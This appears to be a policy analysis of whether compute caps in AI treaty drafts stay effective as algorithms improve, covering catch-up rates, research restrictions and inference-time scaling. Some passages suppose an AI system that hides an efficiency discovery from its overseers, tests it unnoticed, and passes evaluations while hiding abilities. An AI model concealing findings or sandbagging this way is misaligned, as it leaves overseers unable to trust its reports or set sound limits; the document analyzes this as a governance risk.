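Catch-up can be faster because a later developer knows that the capability is achievable, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on text that the first model generated. Frontier progress is harder to measure because measuring it requires knowing how well old methods would have worked with much more compute than anyone gave them, which researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

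Under a cap, the catch-up rate matters first and the frontier rate matters later. Suppose the best model took 10^26 FLOP to train when a cap of 10^24 FLOP came into force. As long as developers can study that model and train on its outputs, the compute needed to match it falls at the catch-up rate. Once models under the cap match it, developers have no stronger model to learn from, and further gains come at the frontier rate. Ho similarly argues that distillation reduces the compute needed to match a larger model but does not give access to higher capabilities.

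A treaty meant to stop existing dangerous abilities from spreading should plan for the catch-up rate. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, which no existing model approaches, the frontier rate matters too. Under a cap far below the compute used to train the best existing models, developers would first progress at the faster catch-up rate.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, a capability that takes C₁ operations today comes under a cap of C₂ after

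t = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln g

years. For a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today and a cap of 10^24, the ratio is 100. At 3 times a year, the cap stops excluding that capability after 4.2 years.

| Gain per year | Basis for the rate | Time for a capability to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Cap equivalent to 10^24 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
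| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10× | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 2.0 years | 10^21 FLOP |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP |

Even a large safety margin does not add much time. Lowering a cap by a factor of ten delays the point at which the allowed compute can produce dangerous capability by 2.1 years if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, but by less than seven months if they become 60 times as efficient each year.

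The calculation also assumes that we know how much compute the capability requires today. For a capability that no model has shown, nobody has observed that starting point, and the compute required may fall faster than these rates suggest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of training image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, and argues that gains are often larger before a capability first appears. Earlier methods might have needed an astronomical number of operations to reach the capability, which research had already reduced to a feasible number by the time anyone could measure it.

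### A cap that falls every year

To hold effective compute constant as algorithms improve, the cap after t years must equal the original cap divided by g^t. The last column of the table shows the cap after three years. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, the prohibition threshold falls below 10^22 FLOP by then, the level at which Scher and colleagues would now only begin to monitor training.

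Legal thresholds face pressure in the opposite direction. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the largest training runs keep growing. Like Hooker's moving threshold, this change would suit a filter but not a cap.

Lowering the cap also requires tighter limits on hardware. The cluster of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored needs about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the cap falls to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, the same cluster reaches it in 27 days, and at 4.6 × 10^21 in under three and a half days. To keep the time at two years, the largest unmonitored installation would have to shrink to about 0.6 of one H100 if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 0.07 of one if they improve sixfold. Governments would then have to register or monitor single chips that universities, hospitals and small companies own.

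The falling cap would next reach home computers. A graphics card that performs 10^14 operations per second, about a tenth of an H100's rated speed, can perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year of continuous work. A cap that starts at 10^24 operations would drop below that after 3.2 years if it fell sixfold each year, or after 5.2 years if it fell threefold.

Most of these machines would never train a dangerous model, and many would do no AI work at all. Inspectors would still need to determine what the machines were doing, and Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling. With a high cap, inspectors can check a few large data centers, but with a very low one they would have to check a large share of ordinary computing.

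In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute-based governance to eventually become infeasible if algorithmic progress continues unabated, for instance once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Unlike smuggled chips, which can in principle be found, a training method can't be taken back once researchers know it.

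Governments would also have to choose how fast to lower the cap. If they lower it threefold each year while efficiency grows tenfold, the effective compute available under the cap rises 37-fold in three years. If they lower it tenfold each year while efficiency grows threefold, the cap becomes 37 times stricter than intended over the same period. Errors of this size are plausible because estimates of efficiency growth are uncertain.

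Each revision of the cap also depends on test scores, as the original level did. Regulators would leave the cap too high if models hid abilities, and would lower it too fast if models were tuned to the tests.

### Gains that depend on scale

So far A has depended only on the date, which assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. This assumption may be wrong. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs are not that different.

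Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its improved components one at a time with older versions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test still left the total below 100-fold, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

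In experiments with LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the total gain over an LSTM was about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch to Chinchilla scaling together made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

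On these results, small training runs gained far less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the improvement over the decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gave for hardware. But 10^16 FLOP is only about ten seconds of work for an H100 at its rated speed. The limits in treaty drafts are millions of times higher, and even the 10^22 monitoring threshold is close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 3,360-fold gain. Their finding therefore gives little reason to expect smaller gains for a developer who trains just under a cap of 10^24. The finding would matter more if a cap had already been lowered a long way, because methods that work well at 10^24 FLOP might lose much of their advantage at 10^20.

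Another small-scale experiment also found slow progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained models with public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. (A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell 60-fold each year would prohibit their largest runs within three years.) The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the study left out synthetic data, which may be one of the more important sources of recent gains.

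These two studies are hard to compare with Scher's MIRI estimate, which included everything that helped a model trained with little compute reach a given score, including post-training and the use of outputs from larger models. The small-scale experiments excluded both. A small developer may gain a lot from other people's large models even if it gains little from new network designs.

Part of the historical rate of efficiency improvement came from scaling up, and developers under a fixed compute cap would lose that part. If a method helps more at larger scales, measured efficiency rises whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer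 stays at a factor of two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A exceeds T, they add nothing until T grows. If AI worked this way, a cap on T would eventually become a firm limit on capability. But the formula is only an illustration, and the same appendix gives another possible explanation for the data. Developers may have found methods that favor large scale because they were planning to scale up. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work well just below it, and past progress at small scale would be a poor guide to whether they would find them.

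The evidence for scale dependence is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers it conclusive that progress has favored large scales. Ho gives the evidence considerable weight, but objects that Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated over roughly five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested whether the slope of the scaling curve changed over time and found a negligible effect, although compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate in historical data. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the question. Ho also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. This is a bad sign for a fixed cap, which would create roughly the same situation.

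### Who benefits first

Efficiency gains help both large and small developers, but in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, better algorithms and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the largest developers move ahead again while others catch up with their earlier results.

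As long as there is no ceiling on performance, the largest developers tend to be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, which later become available to everyone. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time in between. Large developers would test their models and share what they find, and might use their stronger models to build defenses, for example by repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defense.

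A compute cap would change this pattern. For capabilities that existing models above the cap already have, the interval remains and equals the erosion time calculated earlier, which is between 1.1 and 4.2 years for a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP when the cap is 10^24. For capabilities that no model has yet, much of the advance warning could disappear. Every developer at the limit can use the same number of operations, and at the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which many organizations can afford. If a new method brought a dangerous capability under the cap, all of them could develop it as soon as the method became known, without a larger developer having found the capability first.

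## Whether a compute cap slows the research that weakens it

Researchers develop new training methods by running experiments, which use compute. A cap might therefore slow the research that weakens it, and so stay effective for longer than past rates of progress suggest. How much longer depends on how large the experiments have to be, and on whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

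### How large the experiments have to be

Small tests are enough to show that some ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was new, it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could see that it was better without training a giant model.

Other ideas do well in small tests but less well in larger ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites industry practitioners who say this happens often, which is why developers repeat promising experiments at larger scale. Small tests can also understate the value of a method that helps more at larger scale. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, such a method would raise k, the return on compute.

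The 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's team was wrong partly because it was based on small models. Within the range of compute the team tested, it and the later Chinchilla law lead to about equally efficient training, and the difference appears only in larger runs. Researchers confined to that range would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. The Chinchilla model, which confirmed the correction, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the formula C ≈ 6ND. Even the strictest general cap in the treaty drafts, 10^24 FLOP, would have allowed that run.

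### A catalog of 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute this kind of research has used. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the three earlier models they build on. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including side experiments that test one component at a time. He also calculated the combined speed of the chips used.

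Many of the compute totals are very small. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, and one H100 at its rated speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in most cases because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and so can be checked without training a whole model. Such innovations can still need a lot of hardware, however, and developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model's training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

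Barnett then asked how many of the innovations various caps would have allowed. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half, as would a hardware limit of eight H100s. Scher estimates that a cap of around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about a day and a half, would have allowed half.

Both limits are much stricter than the prohibitions in the treaty drafts. A budget of 10^21 FLOP is a thousandth of the lowest general training cap, and eight H100s are half the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The catalog also adds up all the experiments behind an innovation, whereas most drafts limit each training run separately. Under those drafts, a project could exceed 10^24 FLOP in total without any of its runs being illegal.

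Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expects the same of US export controls on chips, because rival states probably already own enough hardware for this research.

The compute needed for this research is rising, however. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation with significant training compute will use 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow research noticeably.

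A catalog of past successes is an uncertain guide to how much compute future research will need. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the earlier work that each paper built on. It also leaves out the methods of companies that publish little, and all of post-training. The catalog therefore understates how much compute the research used. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small training runs, so the research may have required less compute than the catalog's figures show.

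The catalog also gives every innovation equal weight, but half of the innovations may not represent half of the progress. The Transformer alone accounts for a large share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and it was among the entries that required the least compute. If the most valuable future discoveries require as little compute, a cap will hardly delay them. If they resemble the Chinchilla correction, a GPT-2-sized cap would block them, though a cap of 10^24 FLOP might not.

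### Whether research can accelerate on fixed hardware

So far, people have done this research. If AI systems take it over, the number of researchers could grow very quickly while the supply of chips stays fixed. Progress could then speed up or stall, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic progress with this formula:

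yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labor. F combines K and L into a single measure of effort. The exponent φ determines whether improvements become easier or harder to find as A rises, λ accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant.

The important number is σ, which measures how easily labor and compute substitute for each other in F. Suppose the two start out equal and equally important, then labor grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort only doubles, and no number of additional researchers could raise it further. If σ is 0, the extra labor doesn't increase research effort at all.

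When AI systems do the research, more efficient algorithms create a feedback loop by letting the same chips run more copies of those systems. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible, though the evidence is mixed. If σ is below 1, progress becomes explosive only when φ is greater than 1. They find this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then also have been enough to make progress explosive.

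The argument for a high σ is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, design sharper tests and learn more from small models. Forethought also estimates that software could improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude, which would leave a lot of room for such progress. The argument for a low σ is that researchers eventually have to test an idea at scale, and reasoning can't replace that test.

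Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of research compute to staff as wages rose relative to the price of compute between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes. Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

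The results differ because an operation became cheaper each year relative to a researcher's wage, while an experiment near the frontier became more expensive as the largest models grew. Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would have little effect if it were constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, either result could be wrong.

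If the second model is right, a cap on training runs would loosen the bottleneck on experiments. Experiments became a bottleneck in that model because the largest AI models kept growing, and a cap ends that growth. A company with 10^26 FLOP for research can run one experiment the size of a 10^26 FLOP training run, or a hundred the size of a 10^24 FLOP run. A cap on single runs would therefore give researchers more full-scale tests for the same money. To keep the bottleneck, governments would also have to limit each developer's total hardware or its total operations over a year.

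### What the 2026 evidence adds

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or human labor, which is close to the situation under a strict hardware limit. Its authors, a group of economists and AI researchers, multiply three quantities. If the product is greater than 1, progress sustains its own acceleration:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

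They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, and estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5).

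The actual figure seems lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

This comparison depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent, roughly the observed value. At tenfold, Ho's best guess, it would be about 7 percent, and the condition would hold. The fourfold productivity gain errs in the other direction, because it is the engineers' own estimate and very likely too high. The data therefore neither establish acceleration nor rule it out. The paper predicts that the effect of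 each extra point is growing.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found a more specific limit when it had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model faster, a task on which people also compete. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had used up the easy ideas. Human experts kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed.

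AI could also cause a temporary spurt of progress if it helps with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process.

Developers are nevertheless giving AI systems much more of this work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if research progress does not accelerate, it would erode a fixed cap within a few years at the rates already observed.

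### When AI systems find the gains

In the equation E = C × A(t), a cap limits compute, C, but leaves algorithmic efficiency, A, free to rise. Once AI systems do most of the research, A depends mainly on what those systems do rather than on what people discover, and so does the capability that a legal training run can produce. Inspectors could still count every operation correctly, but the same number of operations could produce a more capable model as A rises.

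Suppose an AI system with aims its developers did not intend runs most of a company's research. It finds a method that lets 10^24 FLOP achieve what used to take 10^26, and leaves the method out of its reports. Regulators who lower the cap to match published efficiency gains will then set it far too high, even though nobody has exceeded it. The system would have to test the method without its overseers noticing, which is easier if the necessary experiments are as small as many of those in Barnett's catalog.

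A deceptive system could pass its evaluations and also hide discoveries that make the cap obsolete, so the cap could fail for the same reason as the behavioral safeguards it was meant to back up. An honest but very productive system could also make the cap obsolete by improving algorithms faster than governments revise the limit.

The dispute over σ also matters here. If experiments are a bottleneck, a limit on total hardware slows AI researchers whatever their aims, so the cap would remain partly independent of their behavior. If thinking can largely replace experiments, the limit slows them much less.

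Models that can do research are also hard to contain. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He therefore counts models that can substantially speed up AI development as catastrophically dangerous, even if they could do no direct harm. He argues that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

### Restrictions on research

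The usual remedy is to restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft agreement. The draft would restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as better ways to train a model on scattered hardware. Some of this research would continue under monitoring, and the rest would be illegal. The draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

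They give three reasons why a compute cap is not enough. First, steady progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on home computers. Second, a single discovery can bring years' worth of progress at once, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of gains at the usual rate. Third, a kind of AI other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

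The most obvious objection is that such restrictions would be hard to enforce. Scher, who examines 28 ways to verify them, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. Research also leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons program. Scientists could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments might not let rivals inspect classified projects even if they have nothing to hide.

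Scher's main reply is that a secret program can be detected without finding its chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so the program would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Whistleblowers could report it in return for money or asylum. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers singles out whistleblower protections because they require no new technology. Inspectors could also check the training code on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A group that made a discovery on a few hidden chips then couldn't use it on those clusters, although it could still use it on hidden chips.

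The restrictions could be useful without stopping every project. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. At threefold yearly gains, a hundredfold margin would last about 4 years. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10 percent would extend that to about 42 years. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because ten times as many researchers rarely produce ten times the results. With a λ of 0.5 in Whitfill and Wu's formula, the margin would last about 13 years.

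A second objection concerns scientific freedom. Interviewing researchers, monitoring their computers and reviewing papers before publication would be drastic changes for a field that often shares its code openly. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, or suppress legitimate work by applying the rules badly. He also leaves open which research to restrict, and the harm from the rules would depend largely on that choice. The line is hard to draw in advance because nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to.

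Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but reply that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that narrow rules with multilateral oversight would limit abuse. They also argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the agreement would, since a handful of people might control it. This argument persuades only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Their point about home computers appeals to more people, because monitoring ordinary people's machines is arguably more intrusive than monitoring tens of thousands of specialists.

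Automated research weakens these replies. A secret project could copy AI systems instead of recruiting people whose absence from a university might be noticed, or who might report the project for a reward. Once such systems exist, the project still needs chips but no longer needs human experts. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

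Scher's suggestions for this situation include scanning what models write for signs of forbidden research and letting chips run only approved models. Governments could also try to prevent the training of models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of research skill. The limit on code restricts inputs, much like a compute cap, but the test depends on how the model behaves. Scher acknowledges that evaluators cannot yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do, especially when it can tell that it is being tested.

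## How computation at run time raises capability, and what limits on it achieve

Users can make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task, which is called inference-time scaling. This weakens a cap on training compute, because the cap does not count the extra computation. Governments could also cap the compute used to run models, but such a cap limits how much work AI systems do more than how hard a problem they can solve.

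### Three ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest way to raise capability with more computation at run time is to let the model reason for longer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. A pass uses about two operations per parameter. A model that answers immediately has to find the solution in very few passes. If it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, every extra token gives it another pass, and later passes can build on earlier steps or correct them.

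A user can also let the model make many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give 95 percent. But on average only three of the 300 answers will be right, and somebody still has to find one of them. An automatic checker that takes little compute, such as a set of tests for a computer program, can do this. Without one, most of the benefit of making more attempts is lost.

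Agents combine longer reasoning with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes into the text the model reads before its next step. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error message and try again hundreds of times. When the text grows too long to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from there. Tools alone can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without, with the same training compute.

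### Training models to reason

Developers can train a model to make better use of long chains of thought. In one common form of this training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful chains of thought more likely.

In the best-known early results, from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 50 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at a high effort setting, scored 77 and 95 percent on the same tests. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Spending that compute on more pre-training instead would have changed the scores very little. The comparison does not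 separate the effect of the new training from that of the much longer reasoning it made possible.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. If pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure given earlier for DeepSeek-V3, the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have prohibited this, because it is six times the agreement's separate limit on post-training older models.

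A training cap can therefore cover reasoning training if it counts post-training. But it does not count the operations used to generate long chains of thought when users run the trained model.

### The exchange rate between training and running

Before reasoning models existed, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute on each task. The last column of the table applies these estimates to a model trained at the strictest general cap.

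| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute | Training compute matched by a model trained with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times | 10^25 FLOP |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times | 10^26 FLOP |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP |

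The largest savings in training compute appeared only in programming and formal mathematics, where software can check the answers. Where answers were harder to check, repeated attempts reduced training compute by at most a factor of 10, in exchange for about 28 times more inference.

The trade-off also has a limited range. Villalobos and Atkinson trained agents to play the board game Hex and varied how many possible continuations they searched before each move. Agents with less training could partly make up for it by searching more, but the trade-off disappeared as play approached perfection. Combining techniques usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because many of them work in the same way. For most purposes, Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save no more than a factor of 100 to 1,000.

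These estimates describe models that used little compute per task. Reasoning models already use much more, so their normal performance includes some of the gains in the table, and a developer today may gain less from adding compute.

More recently, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) analyzed published test scores. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for ordinary language tasks.

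Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and that the returns from extra tokens flattened in every period since 2024. The comparison is rough because the models grouped by training compute came from different developers and used different methods. A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every reasoning setting. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

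Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful because the best performance still requires a lot of training. This is a good argument for using a threshold to identify the strongest models, but a weaker one for a cap, because a model trained under the cap can become dangerous with enough run-time compute even if a larger model would do better.

### What larger budgets achieved in 2026

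The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this effect most thoroughly in computer hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

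Four months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the gains in human working time. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, this horizon grew from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. These are fitted estimates for a narrow set of tasks, and the upper values are less certain because the suite is small and has few long tasks.

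The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI found that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a test by Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

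Newer models gain more from a larger token budget. AISI estimates that progress among the best models over the past year looks about 60 percent faster when each model gets 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. So a government that bases a cap on tests with small token budgets could underestimate both what models trained below the cap can do and how quickly they are improving.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including AISI's cyber tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points, though the sample was only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million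 tokens also increased scores by about 12 points.

On two software benchmarks, the same experiments found almost no gain beyond the budgets that testers normally use. Raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reported gains of about 25 percent on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, which is compatible with this result because most of the improvement comes before the usual limit. A curve can therefore look steep or flat depending on where the measurements begin.

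### Where returns flatten and why checking matters

Extra compute helped least on HealthBench, where models answer medical questions and are scored on doctors' criteria. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising it to 10 million added 0.3 points. Models answering these questions get no test results or error messages showing that their advice is incomplete.

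McFadyen and colleagues also measured the value of a checker directly. In some runs, software told the model whether each answer was correct, while in others it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing multiple submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because the main scoring method counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When only the last submission counted, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench in particular, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

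A curve can also flatten because a model has almost finished the task or because it cannot get any further. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving after completing few steps, while its much newer Mythos Preview leveled off after completing most of them. AISI had earlier found that an older version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The simulated networks lacked security features that real ones have, so they are easier to attack than a well-defended company.

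Results in mathematics show how much the approach can achieve with a reliable checker. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 important unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. Five AI models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. Each model had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

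Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with a nominal $20,000 or so for the original run. About eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. One of the additional solutions disproved a 1931 conjecture of Erdős. Two of the four attempts at that problem succeeded, costing $405 and $1,384.

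Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the other problems, all failed. This is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra couldn't solve them, because it tried each one only two to five times. A model that solves a problem one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve. AI or people could therefore solve some of those problems, though this doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would have done with a larger budget.

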